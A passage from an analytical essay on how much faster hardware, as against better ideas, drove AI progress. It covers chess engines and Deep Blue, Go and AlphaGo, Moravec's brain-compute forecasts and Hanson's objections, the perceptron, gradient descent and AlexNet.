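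Twenty games are too few to measure an advantage precisely. By the formula Heinz uses, a score of 15 out of 20 means, with 95 percent confidence, a true advantage of between about 40 and 480 points. He reanalysed seven published experiments and concluded that none had measured the differences reliably. One of them, with only 16 games per match, was too small to show whether search makes up for missing chess knowledge. In that experiment, the chess machine Hitech gained 195 points per half-move, while Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge, gained 232.

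In his own experiment, Heinz used the commercial program Fritz 6 and played between 1,050 and 3,000 games per match. Searching seven half-moves ahead instead of six added 169 points, while searching twelve instead of eleven added 84. He found with 95 percent confidence that the gains shrank, but couldn't determine exactly how fast. The deeper version lost about 11 percent of its games at most depths, but as depth increased it won less often and drew more, with draws rising from 30 to 52 percent.

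If searching one half-move deeper takes six times the speed, doubling the speed adds $\ln 2 / \ln 6 \approx 0.39$ of a half-move. Multiplying a result in rating points per half-move by 0.39 converts it to rating points per doubling.

| Experiment | Half-moves searched | Points per extra half-move | Points per doubling of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle, first | 3 to 8 | 246 | 95 |
| Belle, second | 4 to 9 | 217 | 84 |
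| Fritz 6 | 6 to 7 | 169 | 65 |
| Fritz 6 | 11 to 12 | 84 | 32 |

The conversion is rough for Fritz, which also used selective search. If searching one more half-move took only four times the speed, the last figure would be 42. Still, the conversion fits the experience of people who ran chess programs. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) reports that ten years earlier people thought doubling the speed added 50 points, and that the estimate had since fallen to about 30.

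Speed therefore has diminishing but still substantial returns in chess. Making a machine 1,000 times faster takes about ten doublings, which would add about 950 rating points at Belle's rate and about 325 at the lowest rate in the table. Even a 325-point lead would be enough for the faster machine to score 87 percent against the slower one.

### Deep Blue

The engineers who built Deep Blue began with much slower machines. ChipTest, built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, searched about 500,000 positions a second. Its successor, Deep Thought, searched about 700,000 and in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Part of the team then moved to IBM and built the first Deep Blue. It searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, but Garry Kasparov, the world champion, beat it 4–2 in February 1996. Drew McDermott, who taught AI, told his students that computers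 would not be able to challenge the best players for many years. In May 1997 a new version of Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5, and McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted that he had been wrong.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the winning machine averaged 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of the match. The machine ran at near 200 million, the figure usually quoted, in quiet positions and peaked at 330 million. It had 480 chess chips, each searching 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. In three minutes it could search every line to an average depth of 12.2 half-moves. Without alpha-beta pruning, a program running at the same speed would have reached fewer than seven.

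Speed probably made only a modest difference between the two matches. By the team's rule of thumb of 200 points for a tenfold speedup, going from 50–100 million positions a second to 126 million added between 20 and 80 points. Campbell and colleagues thought the 1996 machine already searched acceptably well, and they spent the vast majority of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function, which scores positions. The new chips recognised over 8,000 features, up from about 6,400. The engineers added some of these in response to problems in the games against Kasparov and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They also gave the machine a database of grandmaster games. Six games are far too few to show how much each change contributed.

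The search was also less uniform than the term "brute force" suggests. Deep Thought had lost a correspondence match to Mike Valvo, who evidently searched much further ahead along the lines that mattered. The team concluded that strong players can calculate further ahead than any uniform search can reach, so Deep Blue followed forcing sequences, such as checks and threats with few sensible replies, well past the normal depth. This reduced the depth of its full search, which guarded against simple errors, by about two half-moves.

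Adding knowledge to a chess program usually slows it down, because each new feature takes time to compute, and the lost speed can make the program play worse. Deep Blue's chips scored a position in a fixed time however many features the engineers used, so the engineers could add knowledge without reducing search depth. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, wrote that speed, "though secondary, remained important". He also thought that newer manufacturing would allow a chip to search 30 million positions a second, which might make it possible to defeat the world champion with a desktop computer.

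### Old programs on new machines

Grace found that chess programs had improved by about 50 points a year for four decades. She estimates that faster hardware contributed roughly half of this, but calls the evidence very noisy. The two effects are hard to separate mainly because programs and machines improved together. David Levy and Monty Newborn, for example, had tried to confirm the figure of 200 points per half-move by noting that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained 200 points for each extra half-move that hardware allowed. Grace points out that this works only if nobody improved the software in those eleven years. Ratings on equivalent hardware show that software does improve. Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, was rated about 200 points below a later version.

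The direct way to divide the credit between hardware and software is to rerun the programs. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, posted by Hippke in 2021, compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. A good home computer had become about eight times as fast between those years. With eight times the computing power, the old version gained 189 points. The newer version was 379 points stronger on a rating list that includes many programs, and by that measure hardware accounts for half the gain. In the Stockfish team's own matches between versions, the gap was 631 points, and by that measure hardware accounts for only 30 percent. Matches between versions of one program tend to exaggerate differences, so half is probably the better estimate. For the same reason, the gains Ken Thompson and Heinz measured may be too high.

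Hippke then ran an older program, Rebel 6, on a modern machine against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which put it 941 ± 63 rating points behind. Rebel's rating was 2,415 on a Pentium in 1996 and 2,689 on the modern machine, a gain of 274 points from about 200 times the computing power. The total gap between the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new one was 1,215 points, so hardware accounted for 23 percent of it and software for 77 percent. This split is approximate because the 1996 rating came from a different list with different opponents.

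These percentages depend on the unit. On the same modern machine, Rebel needed 800 times as much time per move as Stockfish 13 to play equally well, while hardware had improved by a factor of 200. Measured in doublings, software therefore contributed about 56 percent instead of 77. The older of the two Stockfish versions needed 32 times the compute to match the newer one, while hardware had improved eightfold, so software contributed five doublings out of eight. Software's share is larger in rating points in Rebel's case because each doubling of speed adds fewer points than the one before. Hippke similarly argues that no fixed percentage can be right, since software's share grows with the length of the period.

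He had also tried the reverse, running a modern program with less computing power. He estimated that Stockfish 8, from 2016, would play at Kasparov's level on a 486, an ordinary home computer available in 1994. If so, a better program could have beaten Kasparov without a supercomputer, but nobody had written it yet. This is the best evidence in chess for the strong form of the hardware claim, that machines were fast enough and only the ideas were missing.

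But fast machines also help programmers find out which ideas work. The Stockfish team tests new versions by playing them against old ones. Confirming an improvement of 5 rating points takes about 18,600 games, by the formula Heinz uses. One modern processor can play them in 13 days at a minute a game. A processor 1,000 times slower would need 35 years to play them at the same search depth. Programmers in 1994 could perhaps have thought of the ideas behind each of Stockfish's improvements, but they could hardly have tested which ones worked.

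### Go

Computers fast enough to play chess well still played Go badly. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, trying to surround territory. In a yearly competition held until 2000, the best program played strong young players, starting with extra stones as a handicap. According to Grace, the record improved from a handicap of 17 stones to 13 in one year, but didn't improve in three other years.

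The larger number of moves explains only part of this. With 250 choices at each step and ideal ordering, a machine as fast as Deep Blue could search about eight half-moves ahead in three minutes, roughly as far as Belle searched in chess when it reached master level in the early 1980s. The bigger obstacle was evaluating positions. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning. In Go all stones are alike, and whether a group of them is safe may depend on moves far in the future, so a program could search eight half-moves ahead and still be unable to judge the positions it reached.

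In 2006 Go programmers found a way around this, called Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a move, the program plays many games from that point to the end, choosing moves largely at random, and counts how many it wins. It then plays more trial games for the moves that are doing well. Nobody has to write down what a good position looks like, because a finished game has a clear winner.

Monte Carlo tree search was a new idea, but it would have been useless on a machine too slow to play many complete trial games for each move. In the experiments Grace collected, doubling the number of trial games added around 100 points, though the gain shrank with each doubling. Around the middle of the range, a program beat a copy of itself with half the computing power about 65 percent of the time. Better programming still mattered a great deal, since the strong program MoGo needed only 64 trial games per move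 to match a weaker program that played 1,024. Between 2009 and 2013, the program Zen rose by about one amateur grade a year.

AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, added learned evaluation. Its programmers trained neural networks, first on games by human players and then on games the program played against itself. One network identified promising moves, which narrowed the search, and another estimated who was likely to win. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. DeepMind reported that a multi-machine version used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips.

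Its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi in 2017 without any human games. By DeepMind's figures, it examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined a thousand times as many and Deep Blue had averaged more than 2,000 times as many. Yet Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* puts AlphaZero's rating at just below 3,500, far above any human player's. AlphaZero did more calculation on each position, and most of its computation took place earlier, during training. For about nine hours, 5,000 of Google's specialised chips produced practice games, which would have taken a single chip five years. The AI researcher Richard Sutton later based a general argument about computing power on cases like these.

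### Racing fruit flies

Deep Blue proved Dreyfus wrong about chess by counting out moves, the method he had thought insufficient. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) credited the success to a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, well-adjusted scoring and "especially a ten-million-fold increase" in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. Over the same period, the best programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. If the extra search had accounted for the whole rise, each doubling of search would have added about 82 points. That is close to the result of Belle's second experiment, but it ignores any gain from better evaluation, so speed probably contributed less.

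Deep Blue's victory does not refute the dead-end claim. Its chess chips could only play chess, and Moravec rated the rest of the machine at about one three-thousandth of the chips' power. Anyone who saw the match as a step toward general intelligence would need a reason to think a similar search could handle problems without exact rules.

McCarthy thought the field had wasted its opportunity. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a review published the month after the match, he recalled the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's 1965 remark that chess is the Drosophila of AI, a reference to the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study inheritance. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated on breeding flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Before Deep Blue existed, he had already complained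 in a draft (McCarthy, 1989) that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science, and that Deep Thought had needed millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster it beat.

McCarthy named three abilities of human players that chess programmers had neglected. People consider only promising moves. They also reject a move if a similar one failed in a similar position, unless something has changed. An early Soviet program could do this, but programs in 1997 spent most of their time repeatedly rejecting the same moves. Finally, people divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, analyse each part and then consider how they interact. To show the value of this, McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while programs would be unable to search deeply.

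McCarthy conceded that programs played better after about 1969, when programmers stopped having them discard moves that looked unpromising, because the early programs had sometimes discarded good ones. His wide board may also be less of an obstacle than he thought. If it offered four times as many moves, the search depth would fall by a little over a quarter, and Deep Blue would still search about nine half-moves ahead.

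McCarthy was right that champion-level play was possible "with enormously less computation", if the estimate for Stockfish on a 486 is anywhere near correct. He was also partly right about how to achieve it, because Stockfish abandons unpromising lines early. But the programmers who achieved this were competing for rating points, which he had objected to. He had proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, such as one second per move on a single type of machine, so that a programmer could win only by having better ideas.

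McCarthy's explanation of Go has fared worse. In 1997 he wrote that dividing the board into parts was "absolutely necessary" for Go and that nobody knew how to make computers do it well. In 2007 he still called the programs "very bad players" and their weakness scandalous, though he expected researchers to overcome it sooner or later. AlphaGo's programmers did so without writing any procedure for dividing the board. Its networks may have learned to do something similar from the games, but nobody had to understand how first. McCarthy had expected programs to need far less computation during play once people better understood how humans play. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue, but its designers achieved this through computation during training instead of a better understanding of human play.

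## 1998: did AI progress follow the speed of researchers' computers?

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Hans Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace that researchers get faster hardware. In 1976 he had blamed slow machines for much of the field's slow progress. The 1998 claim is easier to check against history, because it implies that progress should have stalled whenever researchers' machines stopped getting faster. Chess programmers usually had much faster computers than other AI researchers, because manufacturers lent them their best machines for the publicity. Moravec thought this explained why chess programs had kept improving while much of AI seemed stuck.

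### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec wrote that computer power in general grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but that an AI program in 1990 still ran at about 1 MIPS, less than his estimate for an insect. AI researchers had got cheaper machines instead of faster ones. The table combines the figures from his paper and his summary of his book.

| Period | Typical price of the computer | Speed available to an AI program |
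|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Several million dollars | Up to about 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | $1 million | About 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1993 | A few thousand dollars | 10 MIPS |
| 1997 | A few thousand dollars | Over 100 MIPS |

Money was the main reason. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, American defence agencies paid for large computers at a few AI centres. Their support fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and when funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, more groups were competing for it. Moravec also blamed habit and a lingering opinion that the early machines should have been fast enough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled McCarthy's joke that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

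After 1990 computers could hardly get any cheaper, so researchers began to benefit from faster hardware. Programs started to read printed text and transcribe speech, and robots drove across the country. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP proved a conjecture in Boolean algebra that mathematicians had been unable to settle for sixty years. The search took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

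Moravec's own field, computer vision, shows the pattern best. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line in live video, at 10 MIPS a more complicated patch of grey, and at 100 MIPS a road. Programs running at 10 MIPS could also find three-dimensional objects in a cluttered bin, but they took about an hour. A robot would need 10,000 MIPS to do this in a few seconds.

Faster machines also changed how people wrote programs. At the end of the 1980s, when computers ran at about 10 MIPS, programs that read text relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recognition program that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

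This history is good evidence that slow machines held back vision and speech, but Moravec goes too far in saying that the field "marked time" for those thirty years. SHRDLU, MYCIN and XCON all date from that period, and each could do something no earlier program could. If progress simply followed computer speed, researchers should not have been able to write them. Moravec could answer that all three worked only within a narrow subject.

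The speed of a single program is also only one measure of researchers' computing power. In 1976 Moravec estimated that sharing a machine left each user with a tenth of its power. By the late 1980s many researchers had a 1-MIPS workstation to themselves, so they could run experiments far more often, although no single experiment could be much bigger. If AI did stall in those years, the size of the largest program they could run must have mattered more than the number of experiments.

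### 100 million MIPS for a brain

To predict when computers would be fast enough for human-level intelligence, Moravec needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because programmers had written vision programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

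$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina and multiplied, which gave 100 million MIPS, or $10^{14}$ instructions per second. He estimated its memory separately, by allowing one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), and got 100 million megabytes.

Moravec thought chess supported his estimate that the brain is equivalent to 100 million MIPS. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine a position, so Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, was equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS machine. That is about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction. If the brain were equivalent to only 10 million MIPS, Kasparov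 would have to use about a third of it, which is also hard to rule out. The chess figure also depends on the program. If Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994, then 10 to 30 MIPS is enough for world-class chess, about a hundred thousand times less than Moravec assumed.

The journal published comments on the paper from Robin Hanson and several other readers. One of them, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, doubted that the retina is typical of the brain, because it is thin, flat and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do more computing. He also objected to comparing the retina and the brain by volume. By his count the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and he concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But multiplying the retina's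 1,000 MIPS by that ratio gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's estimate 10 to 100 times too large.

Sandberg's other calculation gives a higher figure. He divided the cortex into about $10^8$ columns of neurons, each linked to about 1 percent of the others, which makes $10^{14}$ links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and a computer needs one instruction per signal, matching the cortex takes $10^{16}$ instructions per second, or 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that this method counts the brain's activity instead of the useful results. He defended estimating computation from volume because evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, so it should get the most computation out of a given volume, however many neurons that takes. He accepted that the retina might compute either more or less per unit of volume than the rest of the brain.

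Moravec had also changed his own estimate. According to his 2004 account, he began with about 1 trillion operations per second, by comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10 trillion. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 100 trillion. Because the estimate rose a hundredfold as he changed methods, it is uncertain by at least a factor of 100.

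### Whose computer sets the pace?

Hanson asked Moravec which computer's speed was supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. If it was the typical researcher's, Hanson wrote, funders could speed up AI greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the rest, and he asked whether Moravec endorsed that. If it was the fastest machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show that this machine's speed had also stayed flat from 1960 to 1990, but Hanson thought AI researchers had used Connection Machines before 1990.

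Moravec answered that AI had never been able to afford real supercomputers, and that the Connection Machines had been of little use. He said that giving the equipment of 99 percent of AI laboratories to the other 1 percent would have given those few 100 times the power, or about seven years of progress, but he expected the political backlash to cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson replied that by Moravec's logic the scheme would still be worthwhile. A tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers would give each of them ten times as much, or a little over three years of progress if speed doubles every year.

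Moravec then took a much more moderate position than the one in the paper. He wrote that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as 100 trillion operations per second "dumped on a few researchers overnight". He still thought computer power was the pacing factor under current circumstances, and he expected commercial competition to find the best trade-off "between faster typewriters and more monkeys". On this view, speed was the scarcest of several things researchers needed in 1998, but something else could become scarcer later.

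Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Progress had tracked computer speed in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting, but many AI researchers had avoided those subjects because they thought slow computers limited progress there. They had chosen problems they believed were limited by knowledge, and they attributed their slow progress to the huge amount of knowledge someone had to write down. If they were right, faster computers would not have helped them, and Moravec had picked the only subjects in which his thesis held.

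Moravec replied that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made "a giant mistake" in thinking they could reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He argued that most human intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether progress in acquiring that knowledge would also follow hardware speed. Moravec did not answer directly, though he agreed that bigger AI systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering.

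He had a better answer in his own paper. Sphinx II needed a lot of knowledge about how people pronounce words, and a learning program extracted it from recordings, so nobody had to write it down by hand. That learning took computing power. Speech recognition had therefore been limited by both knowledge and speed, and faster machines eased both limits. In 1998 this answer applied to speech and print, but not to the everyday facts that Lenat's team was writing down for Cyc, since nobody had shown that a program could learn those from examples.

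Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, cited the Fifth Generation project as a case where speed had achieved little. He considered both speed and the right structure necessary. Moravec replied that nobody expects a mouse to achieve human intelligence, even though its brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, whereas AI researchers had been working with computers a hundred million times too weak. His comparison supports the idea that some minimum of power is necessary, which Duch had already granted.

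### Fewer researchers with faster machines

A few days later Moravec turned his intuition into a small model. He assumed 1,000 AI researchers, each costing $100,000 a year and using a computer that costs the same. Each computer runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, and the price of computing halves every year. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase. That takes about twenty yearly doublings, so the researchers succeed in about year 20.

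Moravec then imagined dismissing some of the researchers to buy faster machines for the rest. With 500 researchers, each has twice the power and AI arrives in year 19. With 125, it arrives in year 17. With ten, each has a supercomputer that costs $10 million a year, and AI arrives in year 14. These dates assume that the smaller group can make every discovery the thousand would have made.

He described the scheme as using the money saved on researchers, but his figures only divide the existing $100 million computing budget among fewer people. They leave out the salaries of those he dismissed. If the salaries also go to computing, $N$ researchers each have

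$$\frac{2{,}000 - N}{N}$$

times the original power, and since each doubling is worth a year, AI arrives in year $20 - \log_2\frac{2{,}000-N}{N}$.

| Researchers | Power per person, Moravec | Year of AI, Moravec | Power per person, with salaries | Year of AI, with salaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 3 | 18.4 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 15 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 199 | 12.4 |

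Moravec's own figure for ten researchers is 13.4 before rounding. The correction therefore brings AI forward by between half a year and a year. In the last case it doubles the power per person, but doubling the power shortens the wait by only one year. Moravec drew the same conclusion when another reader, David Villa, asked why nobody should spend $20 million or more on a computer for AI. He replied that time increases computer power exponentially while money increases it only linearly, so he was happy to keep "hacking patiently" toward AI around 2020.

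The weak point is the assumption that ten people can do the work of a thousand. The researchers in the original case put in 20,000 person-years and the ten put in 140, so each of the ten would have to make discoveries about 143 times as fast. Moravec himself did not believe they could. He thought AI would take a lot of trial and error and luck, and that luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

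Hanson told him that the model needed the number of trials required, the cost of each, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. It would be even better to have what economists call a production function, which here would give the rate of successful trials for a given number of researchers and speed of their machines. With that and a forecast of hardware prices, one could work out the best way to spend the money. Economists and AI forecasters have since tried to estimate such functions from data.

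The predicted date depends heavily on the choice of function. If only the speed of the individual machine matters, the ten researchers succeed in year 14, as Moravec calculated. If discoveries depend on the total computing done by all the researchers, giving the machines to fewer people gains nothing and AI still arrives in year 20. If discoveries depend only on person-years of work, the ten researchers need 2,000 years.

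Hanson added that if extra researchers never slowed one another down, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. A million researchers could put in 20,000 person-years in about a week. In practice this would not work, because researchers build on earlier results and have to wait for them, so funders should not expect to be able to postpone the field's work until computers are faster. Moravec's thesis is plausible as a claim about what was scarce in the 1990s, but funders can't use it to decide how to divide their money between people and machines.

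### The forecast for the 2020s

Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second, before 2030. He thought machines with human-like abilities would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. The closest match today is a graphics card, which performs the same operation on many numbers at once. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090* gives the speed of Nvidia's best consumer card as 104.8 trillion operations per second on decimal numbers, close to Moravec's target. PC Gamer's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* lists its price as $1,999 and its release date as January 2025. American consumer prices had nearly doubled since 1998, so the card cost roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars, though the buyer still needed a computer to put it in.

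His 1998 forecast of hardware prices was remarkably accurate over 27 years, whereas his 1976 forecast had been much too optimistic. Going from the 500 MIPS of 1998 to 100 million MIPS takes about 17.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, his rate for the 1990s, computers would have got there by 2016. The forecast held even though the pace slowed to about one doubling every 18 months.

The price has since gone up. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the cheapest RTX 5090 in Germany cost over €5,200, about two and a half times Nvidia's list price. HotHardware's *NVIDIA May Push Back Launch Of RTX 50 Super* (2026) attributes the delay of newer cards to a memory chip shortage caused by demand from the AI industry. Moravec expected AI to benefit from a market in cheap computers, but he did not foresee that AI companies would buy enough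 hardware to make home computers more expensive.

The card also matches Moravec's target less closely in use than its specifications suggest. Decimal operations and MIPS are different units, but by a conversion that Grace (2015) used, the target is only about 30 trillion decimal operations per second, and the card's speed is more than three times that. The more serious difference is that the card reaches its full speed only when a program can keep thousands of small processors busy, which Moravec had been unable to do on the Connection Machine. The card also has 32 gigabytes of memory, according to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, while Moravec's estimate for the brain is about 3,000 times that.

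No program that runs on one of these cards has general intelligence. Moravec's paper forecast suitable hardware and only inferred that the programs would follow, so this does not quite contradict it. He also expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the results into each robot. A cheap machine might therefore be fast enough to run an intelligent program but far too slow for developing one.

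Grace thought Moravec's price threshold was too low. A machine that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour is worth about $1 million, a thousand times his threshold. By her figures, computing power equal to Moravec's estimate of the brain became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009 and cost $3 an hour by 2015. She wrote that "we would already be in the robot revolution" if his estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software.

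Moravec's estimate may be wrong. Grace lists others ranging from $10^{16}$ to $10^{25}$ operations per second, and the highest would take about 100 billion RTX 5090s. But his forecast was wrong even if the true figure is higher. If the brain's computing power equals 100 million MIPS, employers could afford that much computing for years while no one had a program that could use it, so something other than speed was holding AI back. If the brain's power is far greater, cheap computers will not match it in the 2020s, and Moravec correctly predicted the price of computing but not when it would be enough.

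## 2011–2022: neural networks and the return of computing power

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in MIT Technology Review that faster hardware would not produce superhuman machines any time soon. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected such machines by about 2045, based on the exponential growth of computing power, and called their arrival the singularity. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves's objection that "it isn't enough to just run today's software faster". They argued that someone would also have to write much smarter software, which they thought required a scientific understanding of human cognition that researchers had barely begun to acquire.

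Allen and Greaves expected that understanding to come slowly. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theory they need for the next advance. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. In the passages excerpted in *Existential risk from AI*, they add that conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted".

Kurzweil had already accepted part of this. In an earlier essay, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he called sufficient hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled every six years and processors' value for money doubled every year. Over twelve years, those rates make programmers 4 times as productive and processors 4,096 times better value. In his reply to Allen, he argued that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. The genome has room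 for only tens of millions of bytes of design information, yet the brain has about 100 trillion connections, so most of the brain's structure must be repeated patterns. He also noted that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines Allen and Greaves's argument and lists three ways to get the software: understand the brain, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three would take too long, but AI Impacts found too little support in their article to judge whether they were right. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand.

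Machine learning offers another way around the problem, because the programmer has to understand the learning procedure but not the finished program. A year after the article appeared, a neural network strikingly demonstrated this in image recognition. It belonged to a family of methods that many AI researchers had dismissed in 1969.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s as a machine that learned to sort pictures into two groups. Each of its many detectors either responded or didn't, depending on some points of the picture. The machine multiplied each response by an adjustable number called a weight, added up the results and put the picture in one group if the total exceeded a threshold and in the other if it didn't. After a mistake, it raised or lowered the weights of the detectors that had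 responded. If any set of weights could sort the examples correctly, this procedure was certain to find one. In 1958 reporters heard that later perceptrons would recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert examined in *Perceptrons* (1969) what no set of weights could do. Take a picture with two points, each seen by its own detector, and suppose the machine should answer yes when exactly one of them is lit. If the weights are $a$ and $b$ and the threshold is $t$, the machine needs

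$$a > t, \qquad b > t, \qquad 0 \le t, \qquad a + b \le t.$$

The first two conditions give $a + b > 2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, $a + b$ is greater than $t$, which contradicts the last condition. The weights therefore do not exist, so no amount of training can find them.

Minsky and Papert proved much more general results. A perceptron can tell whether the number of lit points is odd only if at least one of its detectors looks at all the points in the picture. It can tell whether a figure is all in one piece only if some detector looks at more and more points as the picture gets larger. A perceptron whose detectors each look at only a few points might therefore succeed on small pictures but be unable to succeed on large ones. A year earlier, Papert had complained that Dreyfus claimed a limit without showing where it was. The perceptron proofs did locate a limit, and they make the perceptron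 the best early example of a method whose limits faster hardware could not overcome.

The proofs covered only machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. A machine can solve the problem with two points if it has two intermediate units, one that responds when at least one point is lit and one that responds when both are. A final unit can subtract the second response from the first. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers made a machine more capable, but they judged, without a theorem to support them, that research on such networks would be sterile. Nobody had a good way to train several layers, and many researchers took the book as a judgment on neural networks in general.

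### Learning by gradient descent

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell compares the layers of a neural network to the floors of a tall building. The pixels of a photograph enter at the bottom, each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes them up, and the top layer gives the answer, such as a dog's breed. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, much as a perceptron does. It then applies a simple function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Without this function, the network could do no more than a single layer.

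To train the network, a programmer first chooses a formula that measures how wrong its answers are. The result is called the loss. Gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. If $L$ is the loss and $w$ is a weight, each step replaces

$$w \quad\text{with}\quad w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step.

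Suppose a network has one weight, which it multiplies by the input. The input is 2, the right answer is 10 and the weight is 3, so the network gives 6. The loss is the square of the error, so it is 16, and its slope with respect to the weight is −16. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises from 3 to 3.8, the output becomes 7.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step reduces the loss to about 2.07.

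Training a network with several layers requires a slope for every weight, including those far from the output. Backpropagation, which became widely known in 1986, finds these slopes by working backward from the output layer and applying the chain rule of calculus at each layer. In the language models that Kaplan and colleagues studied, producing a prediction takes about two operations per weight for each word or piece of a word, and finding the slopes takes about four more. Training a model with 1.5 billion weights therefore takes around 9 billion operations for each word or piece of a word.

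The hill-climbing that Minsky described in 1961 finds the slopes by changing each weight separately and checking the effect. For the same model, this would take 1.5 billion trials of 3 billion operations each, or half a billion times as much computation as backpropagation. At one doubling of speed every two years, hardware would need almost 58 years to match this gain from a better algorithm.

Minsky had also worried that hill-climbing would stop at minor peaks. This happens less often in large networks than he feared. The usual explanation is that with millions of weights, some small change nearly always improves the result. But gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best weights.

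### AlexNet

In the 1990s, a group at AT&T trained neural networks to read handwritten digits for the US Postal Service and for banks. In McKinsey's *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cites this work as an example of important research that began with a narrow and tedious problem. The group developed convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in a picture. A layer of 10,000 units that each receive all 10,000 pixels of a small picture has 100 million weights, but it has only 25 if the units share one detector that covers a patch of five by five pixels. Sharing weights also means the network doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the picture.

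In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a much larger network of this kind, later called AlexNet, in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. They trained it on more than a million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, using two graphics processors made for video games. AlexNet won by a wide margin, and within a few years most computer vision researchers were using similar networks.

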